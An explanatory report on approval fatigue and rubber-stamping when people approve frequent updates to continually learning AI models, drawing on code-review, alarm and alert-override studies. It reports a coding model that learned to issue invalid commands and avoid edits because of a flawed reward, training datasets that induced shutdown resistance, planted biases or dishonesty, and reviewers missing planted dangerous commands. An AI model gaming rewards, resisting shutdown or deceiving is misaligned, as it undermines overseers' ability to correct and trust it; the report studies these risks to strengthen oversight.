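# Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping in the human review of frequent AI model updates

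## What a person approves when a deployed model is updated

Human approval of model updates is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that keep changing after release. A person examines each change before it takes effect and approves or rejects it, much as one programmer in code review must accept another's changes before they enter a product. In both cases, people who approve changes all day tend to look less closely at each one. How much this weakens the safeguard depends on what the reviewer has to examine and how often updates arrive.

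### Models that keep learning

Most language models do not learn from the people who use them. A model consists largely of weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit of a network influences another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* defines learning as updating those numbers. Developers adjust the weights during training and then freeze them. When a chatbot appears to remember a user's name, the software has usually fetched it from separately stored notes. To improve a model, the developer gathers feedback, then trains, tests and releases a new version.

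Continual learning means changing a deployed model's weights or stored memory based on what it encounters in use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. With frozen weights, users spend months with the same CodeBot that the evaluators tested, but with continual learning, the weights shift as users accept, reject or correct suggestions, so by month six they are working with a model that nobody evaluated. This can go wrong even if nobody attacks the model, because users who argue with a refusal often have a legitimate reason, and a model that learns from user satisfaction may gradually refuse less.

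The Initiative uses the term only for changes to weights. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) also applies it to an agent that revises its own written instructions while the underlying model stays frozen. A reviewer could face either kind of change, so the wider meaning is more useful for thinking about approval.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already releases new versions of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells automatic retraining from usage feedback to customers including Nvidia, Inc. Russia reports. Other methods are still being researched. One from Google, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, moves what a model has picked up in use into its long-term weights during a scheduled "sleep". A team from six American universities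 had a model rewrite some of its own weights, and the team wants a person to approve every model made this way, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

### From user reactions to a new checkpoint

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its model. Software in the editor records how people respond to the model's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards, or scores for what the model did. A training program then calculates how to adjust all the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The result is a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that the company can test, deploy or restore. Cursor runs the checkpoint through its test suites and deploys it if performance has not fallen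 significantly. Jackson and colleagues mention no human sign-off. A sign-off would naturally come between the tests and the deployment, when the company has a proposed update. This is a change it has prepared but not yet applied, with the data and test results behind it.

Turning users' reactions into rewards takes judgement, because a reaction doesn't directly show whether the model's output was good. A programmer who deletes a suggested line may have disliked it, or may have dropped the feature. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) treats interpreting the reaction as a step that has to come before any learning.

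Cursor got this step wrong at least twice. It originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool with an invalid command. Invalid commands therefore carried no penalty, and training pushed the model towards issuing them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. A person reading the training examples would have found very little evidence of the invalid-command problem, because Cursor had discarded the examples that showed it.

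### What the reviewer can look at

Reviewers may struggle to predict how an update will change a model even if they read its training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built small datasets that read like ordinary training material but push a model towards an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Machine-learning researchers each read eight of these datasets, plus a ninth as an attention check, and guessed the behaviour from a list of eight. In 63% of trials, the 21 who passed the check chose a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Blind guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets induced several behaviours at once. The readers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each trial, and in about a third of trials they opened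 more than the ten examples (out of 150) shown by default.

It is hard to judge how far this carries over to real updates. Ye and colleagues built their datasets to surprise people, and an ordinary batch of user interactions may be easier to assess. On the other hand, their readers knew that each dataset had a side effect and had a list of possible ones, while someone approving a routine update would have neither advantage.

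Training data can have a large hidden effect on a model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 8,747 examples that seemed unrelated to Ronald Reagan and had passed screening by human annotators and language models. The model named Reagan as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training and 98.4% afterwards. A similar dataset, meant to increase the model's preference for New York City, cut it from 75.8% to 3.4%, so even people trying to plant a bias could not always predict which way the model would move.

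Volume is a problem too, as nobody can read billions of tokens. Reviewers could read a summary instead, probably one written by a language model, but a summary can only contain what its writer noticed. Wang and colleagues tried a keyword search and a language model's judgement on the Reagan data, and neither detected anything. In the study by Ye and colleagues, a leading language model outscored the human readers, 86% to 63%, but much of its score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. Counting only the behaviour that each dataset was built to produce, the model scored 57% and the humans 21%, where chance was 12.5%. A machine-written summary might therefore serve a reviewer better than a hurried reading of the data, but the reviewer could not tell from the summary alone whether the model had missed the behaviour that this dataset would produce.

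Test results describe the changed model itself, but averages can hide many changes in individual answers. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, gave models narrow updates, for instance in medicine or law, and recorded every multiple-choice answer that changed. Only about 7–36% of the changed answers fell inside the area the update was meant to affect. For the medical and legal updates to their two main models, accuracy outside that area moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, while 7–13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. A reviewer with a table of average scores would have seen almost none of this. Comparing answers one by one would reveal more, but it works poorly for open-ended chat, where processing the unchanged model's requests in different batches altered the substance of 11–21% of responses. Test results also become outdated if the model keeps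 learning after approval, because users no longer have the checkpoint that was tested.

Whether a reviewer learns more from reading the data or from testing the checkpoint remains an open question.

A change to a model's written memory is much easier to inspect than a change to its weights. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a retail assistant that reported 11,450 orders for 2025 instead of the correct 10,891 because it had counted internal test orders. A user complained, a language model drafted a diagnosis, and the person responsible for the data approved a short rule saying that rows marked as internal are test orders and do not belong in any metric. The weights stayed the same. A reviewer can read such a rule in full, correct it, and delete it later if it causes trouble.

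The reviewer cannot tell from the rule when the system will retrieve it or how it will affect other questions. If a manager asks how many test orders the company ran last month, for example, the approved rule would point the system towards the wrong answer. Snowflake tested the assistant on 33 new questions and found that its lessons helped, but this was a small synthetic test by the vendor.

### Approval fatigue and its causes

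Approval fatigue is the fall in scrutiny per request, whatever the cause, as one person receives more requests to approve. Rubber-stamping is approving without the examination that the approval is supposed to certify. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe programmers clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. One safety system sends its reviewer five requests a day, and the reviewer reads them all. Another sends five hundred, and its reviewer is clicking through by the three-hundredth and lets a malicious action pass, so the system with more human oversight has the worse outcome.

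"Fatigue" is a slightly misleading word for this because it suggests that the reviewer is tired, which is only sometimes true. Attention flags over a long session and recovers with rest, so Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, and it can affect even a well-rested reviewer at the start of a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) proposes it as the reason approvals of AI-written code rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience. Breaks are therefore unlikely to help much. Fewer requests, or requests that look less alike, seem more promising, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions so that the reviewer judges them together.

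A reviewer who has checked two hundred updates and found nothing wrong has learned that their source rarely produces faulty ones, so skimming the next update is a sensible use of time. Rest or a redesigned screen will not change this reviewer's mind. Seeing a larger share of updates that are likely to be bad could, as could better information about the harm a missed fault causes.

Lack of time is the cause of rubber-stamping that has least to do with psychology. A reviewer with forty updates and one hour has ninety seconds for each, however alert and suspicious they are. The remedies are more reviewers, fewer updates or later deadlines, because reminders to be vigilant don't give the reviewer more time.

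*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the subject differently. It distinguishes decision fatigue and disengagement from automation bias, which is accepting a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself, and warns that scrutiny can decay long before any visible failure. Dividing the subject by cause is more practical for choosing a remedy, though, and an organisation could test for the cause without great expense. If the cause is tiredness, scrutiny should recover after a weekend. If it is lack of time, longer deadlines should help. If it is that reviewers expect updates to be good, they should become more careful once they know that more of them are bad.

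Published data rarely show why reviewers catch fewer problems over time. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Tiredness, habituation and a learned expectation of safety would each produce that decline.

### Hit rates and false alarms

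An approval rate is a poor measure of review quality because, when nearly all updates are good, a diligent reviewer and a rubber-stamper will both approve nearly all of them. Two other measures can distinguish them: the hit rate, which is the share of bad updates a reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good updates a reviewer wrongly flags. The table gives an invented example with 100 updates, of which 2 are bad.

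| | Approves everything | Examines each update |
|---|---|---|
| Bad updates caught (of 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Good updates wrongly flagged (of 98) | 0 | 7 |
| Hit rate | 0% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | about 7% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 98 | 92 |

The rubber-stamper makes more correct decisions than the reviewer who examines the updates. Any organisation that scores its reviewers on overall accuracy or speed will prefer the rubber-stamper. The examining reviewer also creates work, because somebody must investigate all eight updates they flag, and seven of those are fine. But they stop one of the two bad updates from reaching users.

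A 50% hit rate may be too optimistic. Anthropic found that testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands across the whole experiment. At that rate, if 2 in every 100 updates were bad, a reviewer would stop about one bad update for every 370 updates reviewed. This is only an illustration, because the testers were reviewing commands, not model updates.

### Evidence from other kinds of review

No study appears to have measured how people approve continual-learning updates. The evidence comes from studies of code reviewers, nurses answering alarms, programmers facing permission prompts, people searching images for rare targets, and content moderators. We can reasonably expect some of the same patterns in people who approve model updates, but the exact figures are much less likely to apply.

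A reviewer can read code line by line, but a list of altered weights is just numbers, and changing a small share of the weights can have a large effect. In an experiment reported by The Rio Times, an AI system edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A code reviewer's habit of worrying less about small changes could therefore be quite misleading.

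A dataset may also be harmful as a whole even though no single example in it is. Code can have similar faults, when two harmless-looking files interact badly, but a code reviewer can often point to a faulty line. In the Reagan data, there was apparently no faulty example to point to. A person who reads half of a code change therefore has some chance of finding the bug, while a person who reads every example in a dataset may still learn nothing about its effect.

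Finally, feedback on a wrong approval may come late or never. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that increased the model's dishonesty, an effect discovered only after deployment. With several updates a day, it would be even harder to tell which one caused a problem, or whether the problem came from the original training. The developer can restore an old checkpoint once it knows that something is wrong, but until then the reviewer may keep counting the update as a good one and become slightly more confident about the next.

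## Setting how much one reviewer reads: evidence from code review

Code review provides the best available evidence of what happens when each reviewer gets more to read. Programmers have approved one another's changes for decades, and their software records every request, comment and approval.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An author submits a change as a pull request, which typically shows the lines added and removed in each file. One or more colleagues read it and comment on particular lines, and the author answers or revises. The reviewers then either reject the request or accept it, which allows the change to be merged into the product. This process grew out of formal code inspection, where people with assigned roles went through the code together in a meeting.

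Someone approving a model update would be in much the same position as a code reviewer, with a change that is probably harmless and other work waiting. Still, applying the figures below to model updates is an inference.

### Lines per hour at Cisco

The best-known advice on reading speed comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), by SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, reports on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, where some 50 programmers used the company's product for ten months on 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers recorded fewer defects per thousand lines when a review request was longer than 200 to 400 lines, or when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear also advised stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

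SmartBear had a commercial interest in the results, but the bigger problem is that its measure, defects found per thousand lines, depends on how many defects the code contains as well as on how many the reviewer catches. Finding two defects in a 200-line request gives a density of 10 per thousand, while finding two in a 1,000-line request gives a density of 2, even if the reviewer caught every defect there. Long requests often consist largely of renamed or generated code, which contains few defects.

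The finding on speed has a similar weakness. Slow reading may help reviewers find defects, but people also slow down when something looks wrong. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the Cisco data cannot show what share of them reviewers found. The data are still useful as a rough warning against reading too fast. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer has about seven seconds for each line, and understanding very likely suffers at much higher speeds.

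### Files at the end of the list

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change of five short files, without telling them that two of the files contained planted defects. One defect was a missing "break" statement, which caused the program to charge British customers double for shipping. The other was in a discount rule. The comment above the code promised 10% off to customers at level 2, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. Half of the experimental conditions put one defective file first and the other last, and the other half swapped them.

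The odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when its file came last. If 60% of reviewers would catch a defect in the first file, 64% lower odds would mean that about 35% catch it in the last, which is a smaller drop than 64%. Position made no detectable difference to the odds of finding the missing "break", possibly because experienced programmers recognise a missing "break" on sight, while the discount error only shows up if the reader compares the code with its description. If so, reviewers are more likely to miss faults that take some thought when they come at the end of a long review.

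The five files had 44 to 63 lines each, so the whole change had at most 315 lines, which is within SmartBear's upper limit of 400. Keeping a review request short evidently does not guarantee that reviewers will read every file with equal care.

Fregnan and colleagues saw the same tendency outside the laboratory. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines added and other likely explanations. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name partly determines how much attention it gets. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best. Nearly 64% either worried that it might make them miss bugs or were unsure whether it might.

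The number of files in a pull request matters as well as their order. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and estimated that each additional file in a request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. These reductions multiply, so going from two files to ten leaves about 48% of the original odds. If a file in a two-file request had a 30% chance of a comment, a file in a ten-file request would have about a 17% chance.

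With those invented starting figures, the reviewer of the longer request would comment on 1.7 files on average, against 0.6 for the shorter one. The reviewer therefore does more work in total but less per file. Some of this drop may be harmless, because a request that touches many files is often a mechanical change, such as a renaming, that needs few comments.

It is less clear whether the extra files let more bugs through. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a missed bug if the next request to change it was a bug fix. By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The rate was higher for requests of two or three files than for requests of around ten, and it was high again for requests of twenty or more. The measure is very loose because it covers only files that somebody later changed, and it counts any bug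 fixed by the next request as missed in the previous review, however old the bug was. The dip at around ten files is too uncertain to use as a target.

### One company's attempt to double its output

The studies discussed so far concern the size of a single request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed mid-sized software company where the number of requests rose sharply. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, excluding requests opened by bots, such as automatic updates to outside code libraries.

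The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of requests as AI-written. The number of developers had also grown, so total volume rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

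| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests with only silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Commented reviews per month by the median reviewer | about 3 | about 3 |

A silent approval is an approval with no written comment. The share of requests with only silent approval hardly moved from about half, but the number of requests grew substantially, and the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, so nearly all of the additional reviews were silent approvals.

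The number of requests that no human reviewed grew even faster, about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total more than tripled.

The row for commented reviews, which stayed flat, is perhaps the most useful one in the table for planning. We might expect that number to have fallen if reviewers had become careless. Reviewers seem to have been able to do a certain number of thorough reviews each month and to have handled everything else more lightly. That fits a shortage of time better than habituation, although both could have contributed.

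A more favourable explanation is that the automated reviewer, which by the end had commented on most requests, may already have made the points that a human would once have made. A person who reads the request, agrees with the automated comments and has nothing to add will approve it silently without rubber-stamping it. He and colleagues could not see how long anybody spent reading, so they can't distinguish careful silent approvals from careless ones.

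Reviewers checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that AI-written requests received about 9% more human comments after the target was set, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. AI-written requests were also no less likely to get a human review. The decline in commenting seems to have affected all code as volume rose.

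The company did not make thorough review faster, either. Among requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times improved mainly because more requests bypassed the queue for thorough review.

### Why reverts stayed flat

Reverts, which are requests that cancel an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all requests than before, whereas their share should have risen if reviewers were missing more bugs. He and colleagues also checked whether the author of an AI-written request opened a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week. Authors did so more often after AI-written requests, but they also opened more requests for new features, and the difference between the two increases, 0.3 percentage points, was indistinguishable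 from zero.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and the best argument against worrying about silent approvals. It has at least three possible explanations.

Human review may never have caught many of the bugs that lead to reverts. An older study by Siy and colleagues, which *Does Order Matter?* cites, found that 75% of the defects caught in code review made software harder to change later but didn't break it right away. If a team stopped catching those defects, its reverts wouldn't rise, but its code would get slower and more expensive to work on, perhaps over years.

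Or the automated reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer did. The timing fits, since automated review spread as human comments declined. But automated review is unlikely to have fully replaced human review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, which took place at a different company, 54% of respondents said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. Even so, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and only 4% thought it had made them worse.

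The harm may also not have appeared yet. AI-written requests increased most steeply after November 2025, and the records stop in April 2026, so much of this code was only a few months old. Bug-fix requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all requests. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug reports, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones.

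A company could find out which of these explanations is right, at some cost:

- It could pick requests at random and require a written human review of each, in addition to the automated one. If these requests caused no fewer problems over the next year or two, human review was adding little.
- It could switch off the automated reviewer for another random group. A rise in reverts there would show that the automated reviewer had been doing the work.
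- To look for delayed harm, it could trace each serious failure back to the change that introduced it. Code from the busy period could then be compared with older code at the same age.

An easier first step would be to compare requests approved without comment to commented requests of similar size by the same author. He and colleagues addressed a different question by comparing AI-written requests with other requests. The easier comparison would still be imperfect, because reviewers presumably comment more on code that worries them. In Rahman's data, files that later needed a bug fix had been slightly more likely to attract comments.

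My best guess would be a mixture of the first two explanations for reverts, with the third still open for everything else.

 

For model updates, a flat revert rate would be weaker evidence still, because problems are so hard to trace to a particular update.

### Open-source AI projects

The company that He and colleagues studied could be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines a much wider sample of 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the nine months to June 2026, in support of a proposal that researchers should have to explain their own work to an auditor.

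Humans reviewed about 80% of the requests with no detectable AI involvement in both periods, but reviewers commented less. In early 2024, they left about four comments per thousand lines on the requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level on requests without detectable AI use and to 36% on requests with it.

Comments per line can fall even if reviewers pay as much attention in total as before. The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted per quarter rose 183%, so reviewers could have written more comments than before and the rate would still have fallen. The line count also includes generated files, which few people would read closely. Still, the pattern matches the one at He's company, where reviewers kept approving changes but their written comments did not keep up.

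AI-written requests also got less review in a simple count, but over the whole period the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors. The unweighted gap was typically about 8 percentage points. In February 2026, for instance, 61.9% of AI-written requests had a human review, against 79.8% of the others. With weighting, the February figures became 74.6% and 76.3%. A simple count gives most weight to the repositories with the most requests, and a few very busy ones had apparently produced most of the gap. The volume or habits of a project may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote a particular change.

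Another weakness of this comparison is that the "no AI" group certainly included some AI-written requests, because many AI tools leave no trace in the finished code.

The difference was sharpest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. The decline was smaller, to a typical 40%, in repositories active throughout the period. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this code was AI-written, and projects may have had good reasons to trust these accounts. A training system that proposes several updates a day would be more like these accounts than like a colleague who sends one request a week. If reviewers treated it the same way, many of its updates would go through unread.

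### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. In the survey, 47% said that since AI-assisted coding arrived, they more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. More people felt pressure to review faster (42% against 13%), and 56% found reviewing more mentally draining. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests).

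These are opinions from the small minority who answered the survey, and people with complaints may have been keener to reply, but they help explain silent approvals. 71% of respondents said they now concentrated more on a change's design and purpose, partly because AI tools deal with small errors, so some silent approvals probably come from people who have checked the design and are satisfied. The answers on thoroughness suggest that many others come from people who ran out of time.

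Reviewers also used to save time by reading a trusted colleague's work more quickly than a newcomer's. One interviewee said he could no longer do this, because he didn't know how much of a change its author had written or even read. Someone approving model updates would have the same difficulty from the start, because the updates come from a training process that takes input from thousands of users.

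AI review tools had not made the workload feel manageable. People who used them reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because people with the longest queues were most likely to try the tools.

### A rule for batch size and reading time

For code, the evidence supports a cautious working limit of 400 lines per request and one hour per sitting, which gives the reviewer nine seconds a line. Difficult code needs a lower limit, and a request of 1,200 lines needs at least three sittings or three reviewers. These numbers rest mainly on the Cisco data, so they are a starting point. A team can improve on them by giving its reviewers batches of different sizes that contain known faults, and finding the size at which the share of faults they catch drops.

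Within a batch, the material most likely to cause harm should come first. The tool should also show which files the reviewer has opened, because a reviewer can approve a batch without opening the files in the middle.

The figures from He suggest a second limit, on the number of batches. An organisation can count how many thorough reviews each person completes in a quiet month and assume about the same number in a busy one. If the number of updates doubles, the organisation needs roughly twice the reviewing hours or has to decide openly which updates get a lighter review. Few teams enforce such limits. Only 18% of those who answered Newman's question had used, or seen anyone use, a rule that blocks oversized requests.

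Lines don't work as a unit for training examples, because one example might be a single sentence and the next a coding session several pages long. The limit has to be in minutes. Suppose that a typical session is 1,200 words long and that a reviewer reads 240 words a minute. The reviewer needs five minutes to read each session and can read at most twelve in an hour, with no time left to think about them. If an update were built from 8,000 sessions, more than 99.8% of them would still be unread after that hour.

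The researchers in Ye's experiment, who guessed the side effects of training datasets, worked much faster, spending about 16 seconds on each example if they read only the ten shown by default. A slower pace might have improved their guesses, but nobody has tested that.

Training examples are easier to split among reviewers than code. Files in a pull request depend on one another, so reviewers who each read only some of them can miss a bug in how two files interact. Most training examples make sense alone, so the tool can draw them at random and show them to each reviewer in a different order, so that no example is always last.

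Splitting the examples among reviewers has a drawback here too. Five people who have each read twelve examples may mistake a harmful tendency for an accident if it is spread thinly across thousands. Somebody has to compare their notes before the decision, with the new checkpoint's test results at hand, and the schedule needs to include time for that.

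## Limiting how often a reviewer is asked: evidence from alarms and permission prompts

A reviewer can receive too many batches even when each one is short enough to read. In hospitals, monitors and prescribing software interrupt nurses and doctors all day, mostly about things that need no action. More recently, programmers have had the same problem with AI coding agents that ask for permission before they run a command.

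An inattentive nurse lets a problem through by ignoring an alarm, whereas an inattentive approver has to click "approve". Nobody has tested whether attention to alarms and attention to approval requests decline in the same way, so applying lessons from alarms to model updates is an inference.

### Alarms in intensive care

People with alarm fatigue respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after being exposed to many that need no action. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco over 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That was 187 a day for each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

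Nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can set one off. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Staff who hear so many alarms that need no action may stop noticing the ones that do. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death made the news in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

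Researchers filmed 38 nurses at a children's hospital for 551 hours to study their responses to bedside monitor alarms, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the median response took 10.4 minutes. Responses became about 15% slower with each hour of the shift, which suggests tiredness. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no detectable difference to response time, although it did in an earlier observation of 36 nurses.

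Nurses who respond slowly to alarms on average can still be good at judging which ones need action. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses took about seven minutes to respond on average, but under one minute when the alarm needed action. They presumably knew which patients were fragile and which alarms were usually false. Reviewers of model updates have fewer such clues, so those who skim most updates may be less able to pick out the one that matters.

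Many of the needless alarms came from settings that people had chosen. The San Francisco hospital had turned on the sound for several alarms that the manufacturer had left silent, including the one for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can persist for days. Drew and colleagues recommended sounding that alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. They also recommended adjustable delays, so that a brief spike in a measurement would not set off an alarm.

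Delaying alarms could prevent many interruptions. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Waiting 30 seconds before sounding would have silenced nearly all of these short alarms, but it would have delayed the others by 30 seconds. The equivalent for a model update would be to rerun a borderline test before calling a person, since some failures will disappear on the second run.

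### When overriding a warning is correct

Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact with another or when the patient may be allergic to it. Doctors can change the prescription or override the warning, and they usually override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, cites a review that put the override rate at 49–96%. Override rates have stayed high, with doctors overriding 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts at the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

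A doctor can have a good reason to override an alert, so these rates don't necessarily show rubber-stamping. The patient may have taken the two flagged drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor for the side effect. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, most of which had pharmacists or other clinicians judge the overrides afterwards. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies.

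Two of the studies show how misleading the override rate can be. One covered dose warnings in intensive care, and the other covered warnings to adjust doses for outpatients with poor kidney function. The table converts their percentages into numbers per 100 alerts.

| Doctor's response, per 100 alerts | Dose alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the alert | 7 | 22 |
| Overrode it appropriately | 83 | 23 |
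| Overrode it inappropriately | 10 | 55 |

The doctors who got the dose alerts overrode more of them, 93 against 78, but made far fewer mistakes. Anyone who used override rates to decide which group needed retraining would have chosen the wrong one. Assessing reviewers of model updates likewise requires checking a sample of their decisions to see whether each was right.

### Frequency, repetition and workload

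*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found no significant relationship between how many alerts 461 hospital doctors saw and the share they overrode. If frequent alerts cause overrides, doctors who saw more alerts should have overridden a larger share. The doctors overrode 93% of alerts even though they saw only 1.3 a day on average.

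The data covered four days, which is too short to show much about what these doctors had already learned from years of poor alerts. Still, they are strong evidence against the idea that people will pay attention to any request as long as it is rare. A doctor who expects an alert to be useless can dismiss it just as quickly when it is the only one that day.

Ancker and colleagues had much more data, from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Besides drug alerts, they studied 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they typically received per patient visit.

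If the acceptance rate drops 30% with each added reminder, extra reminders would reduce the total number accepted as well as the share. The typical clinician received about three reminders a visit and accepted roughly a fifth of them, or 0.6 per visit. At four reminders, a clinician would accept 14% of them, or 0.56 per visit, and at five, about 10%, or 0.49. In the code reviews that Rahman studied, by contrast, extra files meant fewer comments per file but more comments overall.

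These figures compare different clinicians, though, so they cannot prove that cutting one clinician's reminders would raise acceptance. Clinicians with many reminders may have sicker patients, and a flu vaccination is easy to put off when a patient comes in with chest pain. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, which would remove only part of this difference. They also cite a supporting trial of public-health messages, in which each extra message per week reduced by 41% the odds that recipients remembered the content.

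Repetition also reduced acceptance. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in this share. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode it again in 88% of later cases, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it at first. Some of them had probably considered the question already and seen no reason to change their decision.

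Ancker and colleagues found no link with workload, which they measured as patients and visits per year. Time pressure could still matter, because a clinician with an ordinary yearly total can have a very rushed afternoon, which the records did not capture.

They also looked for habituation by following six new reminders from the month each was introduced. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are not many, and these clinicians already received more than 4,000 a year, so they may have stopped paying attention long before the new ones were introduced. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

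Timing probably contributed too. Ancker's reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment, because they had opened the record to do something else. An engineer interrupted while fixing a bug would treat a request to approve a model update the same way.

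### A stream of machine-made updates

Dependabot, a program on the code-hosting site GitHub, is closer to a system that proposes model updates. When one of a project's outside code libraries releases a new version, Dependabot opens a pull request to install it, and a developer decides whether to merge the request. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He et al., 2022) covers 1,823 projects that used Dependabot. The median project had received 204 of these requests.

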